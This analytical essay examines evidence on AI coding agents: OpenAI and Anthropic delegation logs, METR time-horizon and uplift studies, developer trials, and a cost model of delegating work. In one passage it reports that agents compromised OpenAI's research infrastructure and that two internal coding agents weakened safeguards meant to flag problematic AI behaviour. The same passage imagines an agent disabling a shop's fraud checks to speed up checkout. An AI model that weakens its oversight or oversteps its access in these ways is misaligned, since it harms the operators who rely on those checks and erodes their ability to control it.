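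Luu thinks almost all AI-written copies of existing programs are poor quality. One exception is pgrust, a Rust version of the Postgres database. Luu trusted it at first only because its developer, Michael Malis, was a friend. A closer look showed that its testing was thorough enough to uncover bugs in Postgres itself. Outsiders rarely have time for such a check, so they can't easily tell good projects from bad ones.

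The successful projects also had unusual advantages. Anthropic says migrations suit agents because the old code serves as a specification, existing tests show whether the new code works, and each failure becomes the next task. Willison calls the public test suites for browsers a "cheat code". The slow checkout has some of these advantages, because the current version shows what each customer should pay and a benchmark can measure the delay, but a request to keep customers from leaving comes with no existing version or test to check the work against.

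*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* describes a rare case in which there were no existing tests for the intended behaviour. An agent removed a basic assumption that ran through 189 files of a 717,000-line system, and nobody reviewed the code. The author had considered the change practically impossible to make in small steps, and reports that it succeeded. But the same person set the task and judged the outcome, and without tests, an independent engineer would have to examine the system to confirm it.

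Luu still needs this checking, even with better models. In a few hours, Luu can use agents to build personal tools that would once have taken a year or more, including a faster version of a popular code search program. Turning one into a product for other people would take much more work. Luu has moved on to harder projects with each new model, and the gap between what agents can build and what they can verify without close guidance has grown.

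## What company records show about delegated work

People write up the projects they think are interesting. Companies that develop agents also have logs of the work their own staff delegated on ordinary days, including failures, and these are less selective. OpenAI published two accounts based on such logs, on 6 September and 18 November 2026. Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its Claude models lead, and it let METR examine its internal data. These records are mainly evidence about whether agents can work unsupervised and which work people stop doing once they have agents.

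### About half of the three-hour tasks

OpenAI uses "researcher" to mean anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. For the September account, it used an AI agent, called an agentic classifier, to judge how each delegated task ended. It then grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and plotted a success rate only where it had at least 50 sessions and 50 different users.

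OpenAI updated the method for the November account, which gives rates of unassisted completion, meaning that an agent finishes a delegated task without a person stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

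A researcher who gives an agent ten three-hour tasks can therefore expect it to complete four or five without intervention. METR's results suggest a much higher share. On the time-horizon curve used earlier, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 85% of three-hour tasks and 78% of six-hour ones.

The rates also vary widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and answers users' requests. This code is probably the closest thing in OpenAI's data to the slow checkout, because it has to respond quickly to many people at once. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, writes that agents failed 75% of the inference and serving tasks. That overstates the failures, because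 the 75% includes tasks that agents completed after a person stepped in.

In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% unassisted completion rate on shorter tasks only because OpenAI's definition has the intern working under human direction. An agent that needs two corrections on a three-day task can meet that definition, but the task wouldn't count as an unassisted completion.

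### Six agents to a researcher

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the later figure at 5.7 workdays per researcher, or nearly 46 hours of running time a day. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. The September account included subagents, which other agents start, in such peaks, so a researcher with four agents running may be directing only one.

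The cost rose even faster. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. The threshold for the heaviest tenth of users rose from $7,000 to $23,000. OpenAI says the growth may reflect more activity, more expensive models and changes in how the models and harnesses behave, among other factors. Willison (2026) guesses that the steep rise in late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but another company would pay about $550,000 to match the median researcher's October use over 230 working days, which a web shop could hardly afford.

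Some small tasks have disappeared from people's workdays. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where people took their questions instead. Researchers still have to get their experiments working, but they now ask agents for help, which frees the colleagues who used to answer to do other work.

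The logs show that people delegated the choice of what to do much less. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's classification of AI research work, which covers deciding what to work on, design, building, running, analysis and communicating the results. Code made up the largest share in January. By August, technical help and monitoring runs had grown notably, but high-level planning was still a very small share. People set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

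This measure may understate agents' influence because it counts text, and an important decision can take only a few words, such as "use the second dataset". In interviews reported by The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with a sample of ideas from the work behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

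People also have to limit what agents may do. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used to train models and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. EconoTimes also mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI said two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Success rates don't measure this kind of damage. A benchmark might record a success when an agent switches off the shop's fraud checks to make the checkout 50 milliseconds faster, but that could harm the shop far more than a failed attempt that only wastes some computing time.

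### Work that Claude leads

OpenAI's rates cover only the tasks that people chose to delegate, whereas Anthropic tried to measure the share of all its AI research and development that agents do. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

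The level just below full autonomy is "AI-led", where an agent does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. This is close to giving the agent a whole goal. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at least collaborative, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous. The index weights tasks by human working time, so longer tasks count for more.

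The Rundown AI gives an example from Anthropic of Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken data pipeline, then asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix. In the checkout job, the same division of work would leave the engineer to decide at the start that 900 milliseconds is too slow, and at the end whether to release the change.

Anthropic's 26% is compatible with OpenAI's 46% because it isn't a success rate. If people delegate half of their work and agents complete half of what is delegated, agents finish a quarter of all the work. But Anthropic's index allows supervision and corrections, so agents could lead a task that OpenAI would record as needing help.

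Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate that coding agents alone produce a more than twofold gain in a researcher's total output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. The assumption that the new code is as good and as concise is doubtful, since METR's study of maintainers found that much agent-written code was verbose.

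Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, which measured its models' progress instead of code. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment. It estimated that since October 2025 the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

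METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. There is no comparison with Anthropic working without agents. The acceleration estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

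METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, withheld from the public most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. The cuts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on removed material, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

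If the estimate is roughly right, a team can speed up its work a lot with agents while still splitting up most of that work itself, without handing over whole goals. If Claude had done its 26% of the work instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, development would have run about 1.35 times as fast. For it to run 1.9 times as fast, agents would also have to speed up much of the work that people still lead, or other causes, such as more computing power, would have to contribute. The calculation is crude because research progress doesn't rise in proportion to hours saved.

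### A thirty-three-fold gap

Naam argues against METR's chart by comparing benchmark and workplace 80% horizons. Naam converts models' ECI scores into METR horizons for the benchmark figures, and uses OpenAI's November data and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon (a document describing the model and its test results) for the workplace figures. For matched models, the benchmark horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's.

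A second comparison puts the 80% horizon of frontier AI on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam's figure of 12 minutes is consistent with agents completing 46% of tasks of two to four hours. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of OpenAI's two bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A curve of METR's type through the October rates at those midpoints has a slope of 0.46, the same as in the spring example. On this curve, the success rate is 50% for tasks of 2.2 hours and 80% for tasks of 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12. The 16-minute estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve, because it is far below the task lengths in either band.

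The benchmark figure of 26.7 hours is also an extrapolation. On the same slope, an 80% horizon of that length implies a 50% horizon of more than 200 hours. The harder test that Kinniment and colleagues released in November put the strongest models near 40 hours, so the ratios of 133 and 177 are probably several times too high. The 33-fold gap is better supported. Even without the conversion from ECI, the strongest models' 80% horizon of about five hours is 18 times the 16 minutes calculated above and 25 times Naam's 12 minutes.

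Human interventions could account for much of the gap between this horizon and METR's. Agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone in October. If people stepped in on half of the successful tasks of that length, slightly less than the share in OpenAI's September account, then agents finished another 35% with help. A total success rate of 70% would put the 50% horizon at about 20 hours, which is half of METR's figure rather than an eighteenth of it.

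That is an upper limit on what agents can do alone, because some of those tasks would have failed without help. It may also be too generous for October, when agents were finishing more tasks unassisted. But people also intervene when an agent would not otherwise have failed. A researcher who types "use the newer dataset" may be supplying a fact that METR would have put in the instructions. A person may also step in out of impatience or after changing their mind. OpenAI's measure treats all these interventions alike, so the horizon for work that agents could have done alone, given a full brief, is probably between 2 and 20 hours.

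Impossible tasks particularly affect the 80% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. METR uses tasks that people have completed or that experts think people could complete. At work, somebody may ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a fluke, or to speed up a service that is already as fast as its hardware allows. Nobody has published the share of delegated tasks that are impossible, but if it were a fifth, an agent that did every other task perfectly would still succeed only 80% of the time. Excluding that fifth would raise OpenAI's October success rates to 58% and 44%, and the estimated 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes.

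The average also depends on which tasks people delegate. If a team gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and inference-code tasks, OpenAI's rates would produce an average of 52%. If the team came to trust its agents more and made three quarters of the tasks inference code, the average would fall to about 39%, even though the agents were just as good. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign. Such a change could also raise the average without any improvement in the agents, because people may have learned which tasks are worth handing over, as The Rundown AI points out.

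Differences between models are harder to assess. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, stresses that AI companies have unreleased models that are more powerful than their public ones. If OpenAI's researchers were using such models, a comparison with public models would understate the gap. But researchers also use cheaper models for some tasks, which would lower the workplace rates.

METR and OpenAI may also define human time differently. METR's times come from people new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code well, and a newcomer would need three times as long, the 2.2-hour horizon becomes 6.6 hours on METR's scale.

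In an addendum, Naam addresses three objections: that ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies, and that some tasks are impossible. METR's November result largely answers the first, because it leaves a wide gap without using ECI. The second is weak against the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios, which already match the models. The third remains serious, at least for a comparison at 80%. Naam also complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so nobody outside can check whether its agents do better at work. He replies more broadly to the charts' defenders that forecasters did their best without workplace data and should use it now that it exists.

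Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. The published rates for March and October show a similar pattern. Fitting the same kind of curve to both months gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and only 16 in October. The 50% horizon rises 2.6-fold, from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, which is a doubling every five months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have risen almost fourfold.

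Agents at OpenAI improved quickly on tasks of several hours, while their estimated reliability on short tasks barely changed. Some of this difference may come from the way the curve is fitted, as METR warns in a note on its method. Impossible tasks would also keep the 80% horizon low, however good the agents became. The slow growth of the 80% horizon is therefore weak evidence that progress in general is slow, but better evidence that a company shouldn't expect dependable agents as soon as the 50% trend suggests.

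The corrections for interventions, impossible tasks and human time are each uncertain, but together they could close the whole gap. If they do, METR's chart may fairly describe what agents can do with a complete brief and a reasonable chance of success, but an engineer at the web shop would seldom delegate under those conditions. A figure close to OpenAI's 46% would be a better starting point for estimating how many of this week's tasks agents will finish, with a lower figure for work on a live system.

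### Companies grading their own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic sell the agents whose work they measured. They published some unflattering results, such as the 25% for inference code, which makes their accounts more believable, but they choose what to count and how to describe it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of one Anthropic report. In the public version, from August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two but called a higher speed-up plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

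AI models also do much of the grading. CAIS's AI reviewers overestimated one model's score on freelance projects almost threefold, and OpenAI's classifier could make similar mistakes. If the classifier wrongly passed one in five failures, a true success rate of about 33% would appear as 46%. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably raises the September rates too, because outcomes are hardest to establish for judgement tasks. Comparisons over time are more reliable if the classifier makes the same errors in March as in October.

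Surveys of staff are weaker evidence than logs. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount, but nobody had to make that trade. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic staff survey on the use of its models provided little evidence about risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and said its own earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

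AI research also differs from most engineers' work. OpenAI's researchers can run far more agents than most companies could afford, and their colleagues build the models. Many of their tasks produce a number that an agent can try to improve, such as a model's error rate, and a failed experiment on a test system usually harms nobody. But their work may be harder to hand over than a web shop's in other ways, since it involves new methods and private software that the models have little information about. The success rate at a web shop could therefore be higher or lower.

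Even perfect logs would not record what would have happened without the agent. They may show that an agent finished the checkout repair alone in two hours, but not whether the engineer would have been quicker doing it by hand, once the time spent on the brief and the review is counted. To find that out, researchers have to randomly choose which tasks people may give to an agent.

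## Trials and surveys of engineers who work with agents

In METR's newest experiment, a pilot, every participant worked with an AI model, and METR randomly assigned which one. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud describe it in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further on new data, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

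Anthropic released the two models about four months apart, so the gain was fast. The job is also much like the slow checkout, where an engineer has to find out where the time goes, try a change and measure again. But METR ran the pilot mainly to test the method, and its researchers publish such notes with less review than their main research.

The 1.8 figure compares working times, so it doesn't measure how much faster the finished scripts ran. Suppose the script first took 60 minutes to run and the Opus 4.6 group had cut this to 20 after eight hours. The Fable 5 group would have reached 20 minutes after 4.4 hours and could have spent the other 3.6 hours reducing it further, but the size of that reduction would depend on how much room for improvement was left. Active time also leaves out the hours when an agent runs and the person does something else, so an agent that works longer between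 messages could save a lot of human time without finishing any sooner.

Comparing two groups of engineers who all have agents cannot show whether the engineers contributed anything. Everyone had eight hours, and an engineer could spend all of them approving whatever the agent suggested. To measure the value of human steering, researchers would have to compare these results with those of agents working alone on the same script. The Accelerate Bench results show that agents can do similar jobs alone.

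### Developers who won't work without AI

METR's earlier trials did compare work with and without AI. The first ran from February to June 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced open-source developers brought 246 tasks from mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed AI on some tasks and forbade it on the others. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

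In METR's trial, whose participants were all senior developers working on code they knew well, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, as *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes in its review of such experiments. In earlier trials, developers with GitHub Copilot finished a JavaScript task 55.8% faster, and a trial with 4,867 developers at several large companies found an average gain of 26%. That gain went mostly to junior developers, while seniors who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

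METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. These are the results of both trials, as METR (2026) gave them in February:

| Developers | Period | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group of 16 | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original group | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
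| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect. METR nevertheless thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, because the trial had begun to lose the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

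A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will show no time saved.

Other problems were smaller. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long the first task had taken. Others wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away regardless of what they thought of AI. METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of any speed-up, but its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, says the same results suggest that recent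 models cause "material acceleration".

The refusals may be better evidence than the times of whether people stop doing tasks by hand. These developers chose their own tasks and METR paid them, yet many wouldn't risk having to do certain tasks without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. The developers may have been wrong about how much time AI saved, as the first group was in early 2025, but they still gave up doing some tasks by hand.

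### Old tasks and new ones

When a tool makes one kind of work cheap, people do more of it, and the measured speed-up then depends on which tasks researchers count. In a note from May, METR (2026) distinguishes old tasks, which fill a typical day before AI is available, from new tasks, which fill a typical day afterwards. It gives reasons to expect that

$$U_{\text{old}} \leq U_{\text{value}} \leq U_{\text{new}}$$

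where *U* is uplift, the productivity gain from AI. The first term measures it on old tasks, the second by the value of what people produce, and the third on new tasks.

Suppose an engineer at the web shop used to spend 35 hours a week on work that agents don't speed up, and five hours on one sales dashboard. With an agent, the dashboard takes half an hour, so the same week's work takes 35.5 hours instead of 40, a speed-up of 1.13. Because dashboards now take so little time, the engineer starts making 20 a week, which takes ten hours, and spends the other 30 on the rest of the job. That new week's work would take 130 hours without the agent, so the speed-up on the new tasks is 3.25. But the 19 extra dashboards can't have been worth five hours each, or the engineer would have made them before. The gain in value is between these two speed-ups.

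In this example, nobody makes dashboards by hand any more, but that has freed only four and a half hours of the old week. The change would look far larger in logs of what people delegate to agents, because the logs record all 20 dashboards. This is one reason to treat time savings calculated from such logs as upper limits. METR's *Notes* list a study that does this, in which Amy Deng used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to set an upper bound on their productivity gains.

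In a survey, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster people worked with AI around March 2026 and how much more value they produced. METR considers surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. To answer these questions, developers had to imagine a week without AI, which many hadn't experienced for some time by 2026.

### Before and after at whole companies

Companies can't easily forbid half their engineers to use AI for a year, so most studies at this scale compare engineers before and after they start using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not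 limit spending on AI tools, and the researchers regard its results as an upper bound, not an industry average.

Early adopters already produced far more pull requests than their colleagues before they used AI, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated AI's effect. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If one developer goes from ten pull requests a month to 13 while those colleagues go from ten to 11, the estimated effect of AI is a rise of about 18% (13 versus 11) rather than the unadjusted 30%.

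Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, up to 1.5 times the old level. The company as a whole approached its target in the tenth month. By the end of the period, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, up from almost none at the start.

The added pull requests were larger than before, and more of them were new features and bug fixes, which suggests that engineers didn't double the count just by cutting the same work into smaller pieces. This is rare evidence from ordinary company work that the pieces are growing. Verbose code also makes a pull request larger, so this doesn't prove that engineers delegate bigger goals. The gains were concentrated in newer code and almost absent from old code. A web shop's checkout is often among the company's oldest code, so an engineer working on it might see little of the 1.5-fold gain.

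Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. Within months, automatic review covered more of them than human review did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers had to undo or repair merged changes at about the same rate as before, so lighter review didn't visibly harm the code during the study. It could still cause harm later, for example if nobody understands the code well enough to change it.

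Microsoft's rollout of agents in early 2026 had a smaller measured effect. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of the company's engineers and estimated that those who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. The gain lasted throughout the four months observed. The engineers had already had AI code completion and chat for several years, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to those tools.

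Engineers were more likely to try Copilot CLI if their colleagues used it. The odds that an engineer would try it in a given week were more than three times as high when more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager used it as when nobody did. This may be partly because colleagues in the same group do similar work. But if habits spread between colleagues, two companies with the same agents could stop doing tasks by hand at quite different times.

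A US export-control order created something closer to an experiment when it cut developers off from Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after they got it, until the start of July. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), Yining Hua of Harvard examined pull requests on GitHub, where most open-source developers share code. The share of the affected developers' pull requests that got merged was 1.4 percentage points higher while Fable 5 was available than during the suspension, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Most of these developers didn't go straight back to the model, which had appeared in 82.3% of their pull requests in the first three days but appeared in only 26.9% after access returned.

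Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper, reports that the paper compared 297 affected developers with 8,908 others. It also reports that five ordinary model upgrades during 2026 raised pull requests merged per week by only 2.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results look hard to reconcile with METR's pilot, where Fable 5 nearly halved the working time. However, the suspension mostly sent developers back to Opus 4.8, a newer model than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot. The results also rely on merges rather than working time. According to Pipeline Mag, developers merged about 95% of these pull requests themselves, so a merge shows only that the author considered the work finished, not how long it took or how good it was. Hua hypothesizes that the tasks people give to agents may already be within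 the older model's ability. METR's participants, by contrast, had a job with no natural end, so a better model could always save more time.

If Hua is right, a stronger model changes little until people ask it for more. An engineer who still asks for an index, for example, gets the same index as before. Data from the company studied by He and colleagues fit this view. The gain for AI users wasn't clearly larger after any of three major model releases, but it did grow as each developer gained experience.

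### More code than finished software

A company wants working software in customers' hands, and the gains shrink on the way there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The comparison covers code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone until a task is done. A developer who adopts all three produces this much more:

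| Output | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this by a shortage of human effort at the later stages, where people review changes and decide what to release. In their model, the output of each stage combines with human work at the next. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace the other, at 0.25, where zero would mean not at all. With equal weights on the two inputs, chosen only to keep the example simple, the formula for a single stage is

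$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *X* is the output of the stage before, *H* is human effort and *Y* is the result, and all three start at 1. If AI multiplies *X* by 2.8 and people work as much as before, *Y* rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would bring it to no more than 1.26. If human effort doubles as well, *Y* reaches about 2.3.

At the web shop, agents might produce three versions of the checkout repair in the time an engineer used to need for one, but someone still has to pick one, release it to a few customers and watch the live system. An agent that also took over those steps would remove the limit, so the estimate applies to how people worked with the tools of 2022 to early 2026, not necessarily to agents in general. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck at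 Anthropic that would stop development from speeding up further over the next year.

Customers may be a bottleneck as well. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications rose on most of four large app marketplaces from mid-2025, but use of new applications in the first three months after launch did not rise on any of the four. The extra applications may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data also leaves out software that companies write for internal use, where an engineer can give a small tool directly to the one colleague who needs it.

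Other measurements show more damage than He and colleagues found. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams up to May 2026. Individual developers kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than those gains. The company that He and colleagues studied may have managed the change better. Its engineers had generous budgets and many new projects, whereas Faros's records cover thousands of teams.

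### What engineers say and what they do

The surveys are more favourable than these records. In 2025 DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, found that most developers felt AI had boosted their work. *Vibe Coding* compares this with Faros data from the same period, in which the time spent reviewing pull requests rose steeply. Both can be true, because developers notice the time they save writing a change, while someone else often spends the extra time reviewing it.

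Engineers also report using AI far more than they report trusting it. In a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, more than 70% of developers said they used it daily. But Stack Overflow, a programming site, surveyed more than 49,000 people in 2025 and found that trust in AI was falling and that developers were "willing but reluctant" to use it, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues report. Some employers require engineers to use AI. The e-commerce company Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase fired engineers who did not adopt the tools.

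Engineers' handling of agents' code suggests more trust, or at least less checking, than their survey answers do. At He and colleagues' company, reviewers approved more and more changes without comment. Among the GitHub developers Hua studied, 90% of pull requests had no approval from a second account, according to Pipeline Mag, though many of these were for people's own projects, which often have no second reviewer. An engineer who distrusts agents in general can still approve the fifteenth change of the day with little checking because the first fourteen were fine. Researchers would miss this if they asked only about trust, and they can't tell from approval logs alone whether a reviewer was confident or tired.

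Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked attendees of an internal training day on agents how their work had changed, and received 609 answers. Some said they put the time they saved into documentation, prototypes and tools for their team. This fits the dashboard example, in which freed time goes into work that nobody would have done before. The respondents had chosen to attend the training, so they are probably more enthusiastic about agents than most.

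People also ask agents to do more than write code. Pipeline Mag reports that JetBrains Research, part of a company that makes programming tools, analysed 4,782 real agent sessions. New features made up 18.9% and bug fixes 25.9%, although it is unclear whether these shares cover all sessions or only those with several messages. The rest included questions, planning, review and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Developers who ask an agent to help them plan or review still do part of that work themselves, but the shares don't show how many hours they spend on it.

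Junior engineers have the most to lose if small tasks disappear, because companies often give them these tasks to learn on. The evidence on who gains from AI has changed with the tools. Code completion mostly helped juniors in the trial with 4,867 developers, whereas He and colleagues found similar gains at every level of seniority. They also cite research in which the extra output shifted maintenance work onto a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

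These studies measure the output of people who already have jobs, so they don't settle what happens to hiring. A company could stop recruiting beginners without changing the results. A manager whose juniors now produce twice as much might want more of them, or might decide that one is enough. If people who can judge code changes are scarce, employers have a reason to prefer experienced engineers today, but they will also need people to replace them. To separate the effect of agents from that of a weak economy, researchers would need to compare hiring at similar companies that adopted agents at different times, much as He and colleagues compared developers.

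## When it pays to hand over the whole job

Handing a whole job to an agent can take less of engineers' time than splitting it up, even if the agent fails more often, because splitting the job, briefing the agent on each piece and checking the results all take time. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October. That rate seems too low to trust them with a week's work, but a company that wants to save its engineers' time has to compare the total hours under both arrangements.

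### A simple model of delegation

The model below is an illustration and uses invented numbers, apart from the 46%. A person describes a task to an agent, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. The expected human time is

$$H = S + C + (1-p)\,M$$

where *S* is the time to specify the task, *C* the time to check the result, *p* the agent's chance of success and *M* the time the task takes by hand. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, use almost the same formula to estimate how much time AI could save professionals in 44 occupations.

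If a four-hour task takes a quarter of an hour to specify and half an hour to check, and the agent succeeds 46% of the time, delegating it takes 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.54 × 4 = 2.91 hours of human time on average, which saves about an hour. Ten such tasks make up a 40-hour job. If splitting the job takes three hours, the total comes to 32.1 hours.

Now suppose the engineer gives the agent the same job whole, and spends one hour specifying it and four checking the result. This beats splitting it up if the agent succeeds more than about 32% of the time. If checking takes 12 hours, the agent has to succeed more than about 52% of the time.

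The difference comes from the hours people spend whether or not the agent succeeds. Splitting the job, then specifying and checking ten tasks, takes 10.5 hours, while specifying and checking the whole job takes five. The 5.5 hours saved are about 14% of 40 hours, so handing over the whole job is still the better choice if the agent fails up to 14 percentage points more often on it than on the pieces. If checking the whole job takes 12 hours, specifying and checking it takes 13, so the agent has to succeed more often on it than on the pieces for handing it over to be worthwhile.

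People could therefore stop splitting work by hand well before agents are reliable, if they can check the results with little effort. An engineer with a trusted checkout benchmark has much less reason to split the job than one who must read every changed file.

A margin of 14 points is small, though. On the time-horizon curve used earlier, an agent with a 40-hour horizon completes 82% of four-hour tasks and 50% of 40-hour ones. That gap is 32 points, so splitting the job would be better, at 17.7 hours against 25 for handing over the whole job. However, the curve compares separate tasks of different lengths, and the gap between a long job and its own pieces may be smaller.

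### What a failure costs

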